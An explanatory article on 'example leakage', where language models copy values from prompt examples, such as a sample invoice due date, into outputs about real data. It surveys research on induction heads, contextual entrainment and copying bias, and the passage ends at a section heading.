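# When AI agents output example data in place of real data

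## What example leakage is and how it differs from other wrong outputs

Example leakage is an error in which a language model returns content from an example in its instructions in place of real data. For instance, a developer who wants a model to read invoices may show it one made-up record so that its answers follow the same layout. If a date or an amount from the made-up record appears in the record for a real invoice, the example has leaked. The error is easy to miss because the copied value is in the correct field and format, and most downstream software will accept it.

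### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. As *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model generates a date in an invoice record the same way, a few characters at a time, and nothing in the procedure records where the characters came from.

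The probabilities depend on the model's weights and the prompt. The weights are numbers that training adjusted as the model learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The prompt is all the text the model receives with a request, including instructions, documents, examples and earlier conversation. Words in the prompt become more probable in the output. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*.

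In few-shot prompting, the developer puts a few in-context examples (sample inputs, outputs or values) before the real input. A zero-shot prompt has none. Doing a task from such examples, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) recount in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that it drew wide attention with GPT-3. The model receives the examples and the real input as one sequence of tokens, and only their position and any labels the developer adds distinguish them.

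Many models now work as agents. An agent is a program that repeatedly has a model choose an action, carries it out, and adds the result to the prompt for the next choice. Most of the actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a search, query a database or edit a file. Agents that write software also find example data in the code itself. A fixture is fixed sample data kept in a repository for tests, and a mock is a fake component that returns preset answers in place of a real service. Both are normal in testing and do harm only when a program meant for real use uses them.

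### An invoice with no due date

Suppose that a prompt asks a model to extract four fields from an invoice and return them as JSON, a common text format for structured data. To show what it wants, the prompt includes one sample record:

```json
{"vendor": "Acme Corp", "invoice_no": "INV-1001",
 "total": "1,250.00 USD", "due_date": "2025-01-31"}
```

The real invoice comes from Harbour Paper Ltd. It has the number HP-7734, a total of 486.20 euros, an issue date of 6 January 2025 and a delivery date of 14 January. It gives no due date. The model returns:

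```json
{"vendor": "Harbour Paper Ltd", "invoice_no": "HP-7734",
 "total": "486.20 EUR", "due_date": "2025-01-31"}
```

Three of the fields are correct, but the fourth contains data from Acme Corp. It should have been null, which is how JSON marks a missing value. Extraction systems are commonly set up to return null in this case. The pipeline in *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), for example, instructs the model to leave missing fields null or empty.

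This output passes a format check. It parses as JSON, has all four keys, and gives the due date as a year-month-day string. It would even pass a rule that the due date must be later than the issue date, since 31 January comes after 6 January.

Real pipelines closely resemble this one. *COVE* (2026) describes a system for verifying model outputs. In its invoice task, the bare request "Extract the invoice details" had produced prose that other programs could not parse. The system adds a list of keys and one worked example of the expected JSON to the prompt. It then compares the output's structure, keys and value types with those of invoice outputs already known to be valid. A due date copied from the worked example would match on all three, but it would fail a test of whether each extracted value occurs in the document's text. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*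 (2025) keeps that test separate from the syntax check.

Models often return wrong values in the correct format, even when the prompt contains no examples. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields to return and their types. On the text portion, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of its responses, but only 82.5% of its values matched the correct answer, and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. Some of these errors were minor because the scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American"). Others were more serious, such as when one model returned "25 to 35" for a product aimed at people aged 15 to 35.

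### What the model is supposed to copy

Developers have reasons to keep the sample record, though leaving it out would be the obvious remedy. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to steer an output's format, tone and structure. It also advises varying them so the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

Research suggests that examples in a prompt help a model mostly by showing it the form of the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models on classification and multiple-choice tasks and replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Performance fell by at most five percentage points in nearly all the models. The examples had helped by supplying the set of possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the layout of question and answer. Replacing the set of answers with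 random English words lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the answer directly.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that examples gave strong newer models almost no advantage on mathematics problems once a scoring error was corrected. Standard scripts took the last number in the output as the answer, so they scored many zero-shot responses incorrectly because those responses put the answer in a box. Under the uncorrected script, examples still gave some benefit even when the researchers replaced the example questions and solutions with "xxx" and kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is ...".

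Examples can teach a model more than layout. Cheng and colleagues found real gains in reasoning for older and weaker models. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which tests models on questions about clock and calendar time, Gemma-2-9B answered 12.0% correctly with no examples, 36.8% with two and 41.4% with eight. In the invoice prompt, though, the developer wants almost nothing from the Acme record except its form: the names of the keys, the order of year, month and day, and a currency code after the amount. Imitating these is harmless, and it is why the record is there. A commenter in the forum thread *Trying out the new AI models* says that the model learns the "shape" of an example but may also mistake its content for something a user really said.

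A single field can involve both form and content. If the Harbour Paper invoice had given its total as "$486.20", the model might be right to follow the example's format and write the dollar sign as "USD". If the supplier were Canadian and billed in Canadian dollars, "USD" would be a factual error, quite possibly copied from the Acme record. A match between output and example doesn't prove that anything went wrong, since a real invoice could come from Acme Corp. In a classification task, the model is meant to answer with one of the labels it has seen, so repeating a label is a fault only when that label is wrong for the new input. The tendency to repeat wrong labels in this way is known as copying bias. Example leakage therefore means that content from an example appears where operational data belongs, that is, the real data that a task is supposed to use or return.

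### Four origins of a wrong value

The Acme date is one of several wrong dates that the model could have put in the empty field.

| Origin of the value | Due date returned | Where the date came from |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from an in-context example | 2025-01-31 | The Acme Corp record in the prompt |
| Recalled from training memory | 2018-06-30 | A template invoice with a similar layout, which many web pages in the training data reproduced |
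| Invented to fit the format | 2025-02-05 | No document; it falls 30 days after issue, a common payment term |
| Taken from the wrong part of the real source | 2025-01-14 | The delivery date on the Harbour Paper invoice |

Copying can happen only when the prompt contains an example, and it often appears when the real input lacks the answer. A developer using GPT-3.5 for financial questions reported this in the forum post *Few-shot examples "leaking" into responses in Q&A system*.

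Training memory is content stored in a model's weights, which the model can reproduce even when it appears nowhere in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case in which the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from OpenBookQA, a published multiple-choice test, then continued with more questions from the same test, in their original order, each with its options and correct answer. On a mathematics test, it also included the worked solutions. None of this was in the prompt or its few-shot examples, so it must have come from training. The paper uses "leaked" examples to mean test questions that ended up in training data, which is a separate problem from example leakage.

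The best evidence of invention comes from inputs that contain no answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when answering in prose, and in all 40 when filling in a JSON form with a required sentiment field. A second experiment used support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 filled in the required sentiment field in all 20 trials, reporting a "frustrated" customer based on a high priority and three earlier contacts. In the free-text field for a customer quotation, it wrote that no quote was available. Usman suggests that models can add a disclaimer in free text but not in a fixed list of options. A required date field doesn't allow a disclaimer either.

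The delivery date is a different kind of mistake because it comes from the real invoice. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) note in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark from the makers of a commercial extraction service, that dense business documents repeat dates, identifiers and amounts in the same format, so a plausible value can end up in the wrong field. Checking that the value appears somewhere in the document will not catch this error. The checks in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) also test whether an amount is near the expected label, such as "Amount Due:", and give a lower score to an amount that appears in the document in another role.

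A single output does not always show which of these happened. The last day of January is a natural guess for a payment deadline, so a model could produce 2025-01-31 without using the Acme record. Changing the sample date to, say, 2025-01-23 and running the same invoice again would help to distinguish the two. If the output changes to 2025-01-23, the model is copying. The causes can also combine, as when a required field makes the model likely to supply some date and the sample record makes it likely to supply a particular one. The four origins classify only where the value came from, not everything that led the model to fill the field.

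### Example leakage and data substitution

The returned date is operational data only in the fourth row of the table. The other three rows are cases of data substitution, which is any use of sample, simulated or invented data in place of operational data. Data substitution also occurs when a program serves records from a test fixture without warning because its database is unreachable, or when a research agent generates plausible measurements because it could not download the real ones. Example leakage is the form of data substitution in which the substitute comes from an in-context example.

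Much of the published evidence concerns the wider class of errors and often can't be used to study example leakage. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Zhang's benchmark of the same name, sorts extraction errors into four types: broken structure, omission, inaccuracy and hallucination. It counts a hallucination whenever the correct entry is null and the model supplies a value, so the Acme date, the template date and the invented date would all qualify. However, its prompts were zero-shot, so the hallucinations it counted cannot include values from a sample record. The same is true of the errors that Singh and colleagues measured, and Usman describes no sample record from which the models could have copied a customer's mood.

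*From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) comes closer to the invoice case because it measured how often models wrote something into fields that were empty on handwritten forms. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 7% of the empty fields. This supports the claim that current models sometimes fill fields they should leave blank, which is a precondition for the Acme error. The study did not trace where the values came from, so it gives no estimate of how often they were copied from an example. Measuring that would require knowing what was in the prompt and tracing particular values from it into the output.

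## How text in a prompt becomes more likely in the output

Two effects help explain how a sample date can end up in the record of a real invoice. Once an output starts to repeat a sequence from the prompt, components called induction heads make whatever came next in that sequence more likely. Contextual entrainment is a broader effect in which a token becomes more likely simply because it appeared earlier. Both effects depend largely on attention heads, although individual neurons can also contribute to copying.

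An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another. Models process text in layers, and each layer has many heads. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. For each token the model processes, a head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information from (or "attends to") the tokens with the largest weights. Researchers can test what a head does by switching it off, usually by setting its output to zero, and checking how the model's predictions change.

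### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. If token A was followed by token B, and A appears again, the head makes B more probable as the next token. Olsson and colleagues write this rule as [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. It takes two heads in different layers:

1. When the model processes B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds information about A to B's position.
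2. When A appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends to positions that hold information about a preceding A. B's position is one of them.
3. The induction head raises the score of B as the next token.

Without the first step, nothing at B's position would connect it to the second A. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) observed these steps in a very small model with two layers and one head in each. They trained it to return the label that followed a given item in a list of items and labels. In the trained model, the first head attended to the previous position, the second attended to the label whose item matched the query, and the final layer output that label. For a simplified version of the model, the researchers proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Three of these accounted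 for the finished induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed slightly sooner.

The rule works for any A and B, including tokens that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head can therefore help reproduce an invoice number that appears only in the prompt.

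Their 2022 paper also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. Across 34 models, the heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt disputed that hypothesis in 2025, arguing that few-shot performance depends mainly on a different group, function vector heads, which carry information about what the task is. The copying rule doesn't depend on how this dispute about task learning is resolved.

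### How the rule applies to the invoice record

A JSON record is much like a list of items and labels. The sample record contains the key "due_date" followed by 2025-01-31. The developer wants the output to use the same keys, so the model will eventually write "due_date" again. An induction head would then make the token that followed the key in the sample more likely, and that token is the start of 2025-01-31.

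The head has to match more than one token. A colon and a quotation mark come just before each of the four values in the record, so a head that matched only the punctuation would have four places to attend to. To single out the date, it must also use the field name a few tokens back. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows for this, since it covers matches on recent tokens as well as the current one.

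Dates usually consist of several tokens. Once the model has written "2025", the output matches a longer stretch of the sample record, which favors "-01" and then "-31". A value that starts as a copy is therefore likely to continue as one. Likewise, "vendor" favors "Acme Corp" and "total" favors "1,250.00". The Harbour Paper invoice supplies correct values that compete with the sample ones for those two fields, but it has no due date to compete with Acme's.

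The field names may not need to be identical. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads follow a looser version of the rule, in which A only has to resemble the earlier token. If so, a key such as "payment_due" could also make the model more likely to output the value that followed "due_date".

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Models can also copy the meaning of a word without copying its tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. The paper's example is "waxwing", a bird name split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing".

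To find the concept heads, the researchers gave a model a random sequence twice, with a word such as "waxwing" after it. They then took each head's output at the position just before the word and inserted it into a run where the sequence did not repeat. If this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They identified the token heads with a similar test that used random tokens. The two sets of heads barely overlapped. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to the end of the word.

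The researchers then switched off each set while the model copied or converted lists of ten words. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b was worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy verbatim. Switching off the token heads stopped it from copying nonsense, though it could still copy English words because either set of heads was enough for that. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

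With 32 token heads switched off, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied. Llama-2-7b kept the meaning of a literary sentence but rearranged its clauses and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b had to copy a Python loop that collected every second item in a list, but rewrote it as a single-line expression.

Concepts can also transfer between languages. The researchers took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

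A date or reference number in an invoice prompt would presumably reach the output mostly by the token route, because its exact characters matter. A product description or a customer's complaint could take either route, so it might appear in the output in different words or another language, where a search for the example's exact text would miss it.

The same experiments offer some evidence that form and content are partly separate inside a model. Inserting the outputs of function vector heads from another translation prompt changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning, while concept heads changed the meaning but kept the language. A model could therefore, in principle, copy the form of a sample record without its values. However, the separation is incomplete. In both Llama models, the same head scored highest both for copying concepts and as a function vector head.

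### Contextual entrainment

Induction heads need a match between the current text and earlier text. Contextual entrainment does not. For a token *w*, its size is the change in log-probability when some context precedes the query:

log p(w | context, query) − log p(w | query)

The first term is the log-probability of *w* given both the context and the query, and the second is its log-probability given the query alone. A positive result means the context made *w* more probable. With natural logarithms, a value of 2.3 means a tenfold rise in probability, and 4.6 means a 100-fold rise.

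Niu and colleagues tested five models: GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama 2, and Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. They asked factual questions and placed one of four types of context before each. For the question of what color mangoes are on the inside, where the correct answer is "orange", the contexts were:

| Context type | Text before the question | Token from the context |
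|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

All four types raised the probability of the token from the context, in every model. Without context, these tokens typically had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and context could raise them by a factor of 10 to 100. Even a random word had this effect, so a link in meaning isn't necessary.

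The meaning of text in a prompt affects how much more likely its words become in the output. When a model was asked where Greece is, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" raised the likelihood of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the likelihood of "Asia". It is unclear whether a made-up invoice is more like the false statement or the true one, since a model has no stored facts about Acme Corp's due date for the invoice to contradict.

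Related context can also help a model give the intended kind of answer. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about the main language of Russia beforehand clarified what kind of answer was wanted, and the model's top answers then included "Spanish".

Zheng and Shi (2026) ran the closest published test to the invoice case, in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a true fact about one subject, then asked for the same kind of fact about another, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Like the Acme date in the Acme record, "Tokyo" is correct where it first appears, but it is the wrong answer for China. Their tests covered 19 kinds of relation, including the colors of objects and the parts of a whole.

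Zheng and Shi measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A token that scores one logit higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. In 1,722 of 2,280 tests, the model favored the correct answer when it saw the question alone, and the added fact reduced the correct answer's lead over the distracting one by at least half a logit. The average reduction in these cases was 3.86 logits, which cuts the odds of the correct answer against the distracting one by a factor of nearly 50. That average excludes cases where the added fact had little or no effect.

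### When a 100-fold rise changes the answer

A large rise in probability doesn't necessarily change the output. Suppose that, without the sample record, a model gives the date 2025-01-31 a probability of 0.1%, and that the sample record raises this to 10%. For simplicity, treat each date as a single token and assume that all the other answers lose probability in proportion. The result depends on what else the model could write:

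| | Invoice states a due date | Invoice states none, but the field is required |
|---|---|---|
| Acme date, before and after | 0.1% → 10% | 0.1% → 10% |
| Best other answer, before and after | 95% → 86% | 5% → 4.5% |
| Most probable answer with the sample record | The correct date | The Acme date |

Contextual entrainment is 4.6 in both columns. In the first, the correct date is still much more likely than the Acme date. In the second, the model had spread its probability over many possible dates, so a probability of 10% is enough to make the Acme date the most likely.

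The error rate also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable answer, it makes no errors on invoices like the first but returns the Acme date for every invoice like the second. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, it returns the Acme date for about one in ten invoices of either kind.

The real invoice is also part of the prompt, so entrainment should raise the probability of its values too. This helps the model output the correct date when the invoice contains it, but if that date is missing, the model is more likely to output the sample date.

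Most of the experiments resemble the first column because they test facts that the models learned in training. In Niu and colleagues' tests on capital cities, distracting context moved the wrong city from an average rank of about 1,757th among possible next tokens to about 38th, but the correct city stayed first. Its average lead over the wrong city shrank from 10.76 logits to 7.69, which still made it about 2,200 times as probable.

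Models' answers can change more often when they write them out in full. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied 26 open models from seven families. They put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much more likely the model became to respond with that whole sentence. To do this, they averaged the formula above over the sentence's tokens. In the six models they studied most closely, the average was 2.02, so a typical token became about 7.5 times as probable. After its first token, the response repeats a sequence from the prompt, so induction heads probably contribute to this increase.

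Liu and Chu also let those six models answer freely and counted how often the correct answer appeared:

| Model | No context | True statement about another subject | False statement about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

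The true statements are a better comparison for a sample record than the false ones, because a model that reads "Tokyo is part of France" and answers "France" may be doing what many users want by relying on the prompt over its training. Instruction tuning reduced the harm from true statements in all three model families Liu and Chu compared, and removed it in Mistral-7B. The scores don't show how many wrong answers were copied from the context, so they can't be used as rates of example leakage.

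The effect also appeared in opinions. Liu and Chu asked the model questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, after showing it an opinion on a different question. When a model would normally give a supportive answer, it still did so 82% of the time after seeing a supportive opinion and 73% after seeing an opposing one.

### The heads behind entrainment

Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible by attaching an adjustable switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to make the correct answer more likely than the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. The method selected roughly 3–10% of the heads, depending on the kind of fact.

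For capital cities, it selected 36 heads. One test prompt included the statement that the capital of Germany is Moscow, and the model then had to name the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among its answers. With the 36 heads turned off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. The model mostly kept its other abilities, and its accuracy on few-shot spelling and translation tasks fell by no more than about three percentage points.

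The selected heads differed between kinds of fact, so Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are task-specific. Two later studies found more overlap. Liu and Chu repeated the search for 16 kinds of fact in each of six models and kept the heads selected in at least half of the searches. These shared heads made up 2–4% of the total. Switching them off reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Switching off the shared heads also raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points with distracting context, but lowered it by 2.3 points without context.

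Zheng and Shi ran one search over a mixture of all their relations and selected 80 heads, 75 of which also appeared in at least one single-relation search. Switching off the mixed set countered the distracting fact about as well as switching off heads chosen for the specific relation, and it did less damage to ordinary answers. The main results held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some heads mattered more for particular relations, but much of the effect seems to come from a mechanism shared across relations. This makes it more plausible that entrainment also affects invoice fields, which none of these studies tested.

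Switching heads off is mainly a research tool because it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online interface don't normally provide. Zheng and Shi also warn against suppressing the use of context in general, because a model that works from documents has to take its answers from the prompt.

### The effect of model size

Larger models resist some kinds of context better and other kinds worse. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in two older model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The table gives the average rise in the distracting token's logit for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, which have 111 million and 13 billion weights. Each sample context in the table comes before "The capital of Germany is".

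| Context type | Sample context | 111 million | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random | Telescope. | 0.82 | 1.97 |

For each type of context, entrainment E roughly follows a power law, E(N) = a·N^b, where N is the number of weights in the model. The exponent b is −0.33 for counterfactual context, −0.14 for related context, +0.09 for irrelevant context and +0.22 for a random word. A model ten times as large would thus show about 27% less entrainment from related context and about 65% more from a random word. In the Pythia models, entrainment also fell with size for the first two types and rose for the other two.

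Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at repeating patterns from the prompt and at rejecting text that conflicts with what they learned in training. The second ability doesn't help against a random word, because the word doesn't conflict with anything the model learned. This interpretation fits the results, but the researchers did not examine the models' internals to test it.

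Related context is the closest of the four to a sample record, although an arbitrary reference number may be more like a random word than the name of a capital. In larger models, related context also raised the correct answer more, so the distracting token's net gain over the correct one fell from 5.71 logits to 0.55. That drop is reassuring only if the model learned the correct answer in training, and it can't have learned there when Harbour Paper expects payment.

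Liu and Chu compared 20 newer models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 72 billion weights. They also found that entrainment from both true statements and opinions declined with size. For opinions in the Qwen3 family, entrainment fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in one about 50 times as large. This decline was modest, since a typical token still became about 28 times as probable in the larger model, compared with 50 times in the smallest.

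For counterfactual context, Kukreja and colleagues found a steep decline with model size, but Liu and Chu found a slight increase. Both studies used false statements about the subject of the question, whereas Niu and colleagues used false statements about another subject. The disagreement may be partly due to how the two studies measured the effect. Kukreja and colleagues measured only the false word, while Liu and Chu averaged over the whole sentence. In "Tokyo is part of France", only the last word is false, so the average mostly reflects words that fit a true statement equally well.

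These experiments show that text in a prompt becomes more likely in the output, but none of their figures is an error rate for a deployed agent. The studies of entrainment mostly measured probabilities, in open models much smaller than today's leading ones and with prompts of a sentence or two. The models answered without first reasoning in writing, a feature that Liu and Chu turned off in Qwen3. Reasoning might allow a model to notice that an invoice has no due date, but the model might also repeat the sample date as it reasons, which would add another copy to the text.

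### Influence without copying

Context can also change the probability of responses other than the context itself, an effect Liu and Chu call "distraction." Unlike entrainment, distraction increased with model size. For an opinion that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question, context raised the average log-probability per token by about 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of a context's topic and style, while smaller ones rely more on repeating its tokens.

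In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) studied a related effect called semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant idea in the prompt steers the output toward related ideas. For example, a model that reads that someone likes yellow may say that the person drives a school bus. To test whether this still happens when the prompt links the idea to a different person, they gave nine models prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" and compared the answers with those to a prompt about Michael alone.

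The Leak-Rate is the share of comparisons in which the answer was closer in meaning to the irrelevant idea when the prompt included that idea than when it did not. Ties count as half, so an idea with no influence would score 50%. All nine models scored above 50% even when the idea belonged to another person, and four scored higher in that case than when it belonged to the person the answer was about. This suggests that using a different company name in a sample record may not keep the record from influencing an answer about a real company.

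In a second experiment, the models guessed the gender of an unnamed person. Some prompts mentioned a place or activity stereotypically associated with women, such as a cosmetics store. When the person only walked past or otherwise encountered it, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral prompt. Across stereotypes about both genders, these incidental mentions had 73% of the effect of saying that the person had shopped there or taken part.

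*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested leading commercial models and found a similar influence on longer texts. A model was given a secret word, told not to mention or hint at it, and asked to write a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and had to choose the one whose writer had been given a particular secret word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

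None of the stories contained the secret word, but five of the seven models identified the right story 64–79% of the time. When the word was "violin", one story described an old stringed instrument and its bow. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below 50%, which suggests that their stories moved away from the secret word. When a stronger instruction told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, six of the seven scored well below 50%, so the word still influenced the stories, but in the opposite direction. Given the word "patience", for instance, one model wrote about a man smashing plates and driving too fast.

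How much the models revealed depended heavily on the task. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Long jokes revealed the secret word in most of the five models tested, but five-paragraph essays revealed it in only one. All five models scored higher when the secret was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 94% with the secret in the user's message and 78% with it in the system prompt. Model size had an effect similar to the one Liu and Chu reported. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights revealed nothing detectable, but the 70-billion version scored 84%.

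The pattern across tasks was different for numbers. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a number private and then gave them unrelated tasks. The number measurably affected the output of most of the models, even though they refused to disclose it. The effect was strongest when the models listed numbers of the same length and close to zero in open-ended writing. Together with the results for stories, this suggests that prompt content influences the output most when the task lets the model choose something of the same kind.

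The private numbers affected the lists mainly because the models avoided them, which is the opposite of entrainment. When the researchers instead used numbers of the same length that weren't marked as private, they could not recover them from the output better than by chance. A sample total in an invoice prompt is more like these unmarked numbers, so the study gives little reason to expect it to influence unrelated figures.

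## Why models copy an example's answer instead of doing the task

Contextual entrainment makes a model more likely to repeat an example's answer, but a model that can work out the right answer will usually still give the right one. Copying errors occur when a model gives the example's answer instead. Researchers have studied these errors mostly in short tasks with one correct answer, where it is easy to check whether a wrong answer matches an example.

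### The formal definition

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) define copying bias for a prompt that contains some example inputs, their answers and a new input. Let S be the set of example answers and y* the correct answer to the new input. A prediction ŷ is a copy when

ŷ ≠ y* and ŷ ∈ S

In other words, the prediction is wrong and is also one of the example answers. In their illustration, the model has to infer from two examples that it should count vowels:

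```
Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →
```

The correct answer is 3. An answer of 2 or 5 is a copy, while 4 is an ordinary mistake.

This definition depends only on the answer, not on how the model reached it. A model that counted each different vowel once would find two in "Octopus" (o and u), and its answer would count as a copy even if the examples had no influence on it. Answers can also match by chance. If a model picked at random from the seven wrong numbers between 1 and 8, 29% of its errors would match one of two different example answers, and 57% would match one of four.

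The definition also misses some real copying. A model that calls a film review "positive" only because the last example was positive will often be right, and the definition excludes correct answers. It also misses partial copies. The Harbour Paper record as a whole differs from the Acme record, so only a field-by-field comparison would catch the copied due date. Even then, a date with Acme's year and month but a different day would count as an ordinary mistake. Copied content that the model rewords also falls outside the definition.

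### How many errors were copies

Ali and colleagues measured what share of nine models' vowel-counting errors were copies of an example's answer. With two examples in the prompt, the share ranged from 38% to 78%, and it was 50% for Llama-3-8B, the largest model. With one example, it was at least 75% for eight of the nine models, but "Dolphin → 2" alone doesn't tell a model what to count, so repeating the 2 is a fair guess. With four examples, Llama-3-8B's share was 79%, not very far above the 57% that random guessing could produce.

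Tasks with more possible answers give better evidence of copying, because a wrong answer would rarely match an example's by chance. When three small models had to form plurals or turn verbs into their "-ing" form, most of their errors were copies of an example's answer. But when Llama-3-8B had to count the objects mentioned in a sentence, copies made up only 10% of its errors with one example and 24% with four.

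The share therefore depends heavily on the task, and none of these figures is a rate for current models. The study included no models larger than 8 billion parameters, and most of them, such as GPT-2 and OPT, were already old when Ali and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in 2024.

### Finding and removing copying neurons

Ali and colleagues suspected that a small group of neurons causes copying across many tasks. A neuron is a unit in one of a model's layers that passes on a single number. They searched for these neurons using only vowel counting:

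1. They generated 400 prompts with two examples each. The two example answers always differed from each other and from the correct answer.
2. They used 300 of the prompts to score neurons, focusing on cases where the model gave one of the example answers.
3. For each neuron, they estimated how much it widened the gap between the probability of an example answer and that of the correct answer.
4. They rescaled each neuron's scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the prompts.
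5. They pruned the neurons that scored above a threshold, which means setting their weights to zero. To choose the threshold, they tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in each layer and kept whichever setting gave the best accuracy on the other 100 prompts.

The third step uses a method called integrated gradients. It raises a neuron's value w from zero to its normal value v in 20 steps. At each step, it calculates how much a tiny change in w would change the gap, and then it adds up the results:

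score = Σᵢ v ∫₀¹ ∂|P(yᵢ) − P(y*)| / ∂w dα, where w = αv

Here yᵢ is an example answer, and α runs from 0 (neuron off) to 1 (neuron at its normal value). The total for each example answer approximates how much the neuron changes the gap. If the gap is 0.10 with the neuron off and 0.40 with it on, the neuron scores about 0.30.

In the ten smaller models, the best setting removed 3–8% of the neurons in a single layer. Ali and colleagues then tried the pruned models on 18 other tasks, such as capitalizing letters, finding the largest number in a list and naming a country's capital. They didn't select new neurons for these tasks. The table shows average accuracy on four tasks that involve changing the form of a word:

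| Model | One example, before → after | Four examples, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16% → 25% | 37% → 47% |
| Bloom-560M | 35% → 42% | 50% → 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% → 73% | 89% → 90% |

Removing the same number of random neurons gave no consistent gain, and neither did training the models on vowel counting. This supports the idea that the selected neurons do something common to many tasks. Removing the selected neurons helped Llama-3-8B only a little, though, especially with four examples.

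Pruning seems to have left useful copying intact. On a test of retrieving facts from prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, a Llama 3.1 model scored 98.4% before pruning and 98.2% after. However, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 12% in Llama-3-8B, but by less than 2% in most of the other models.

### Copying when the task is too hard

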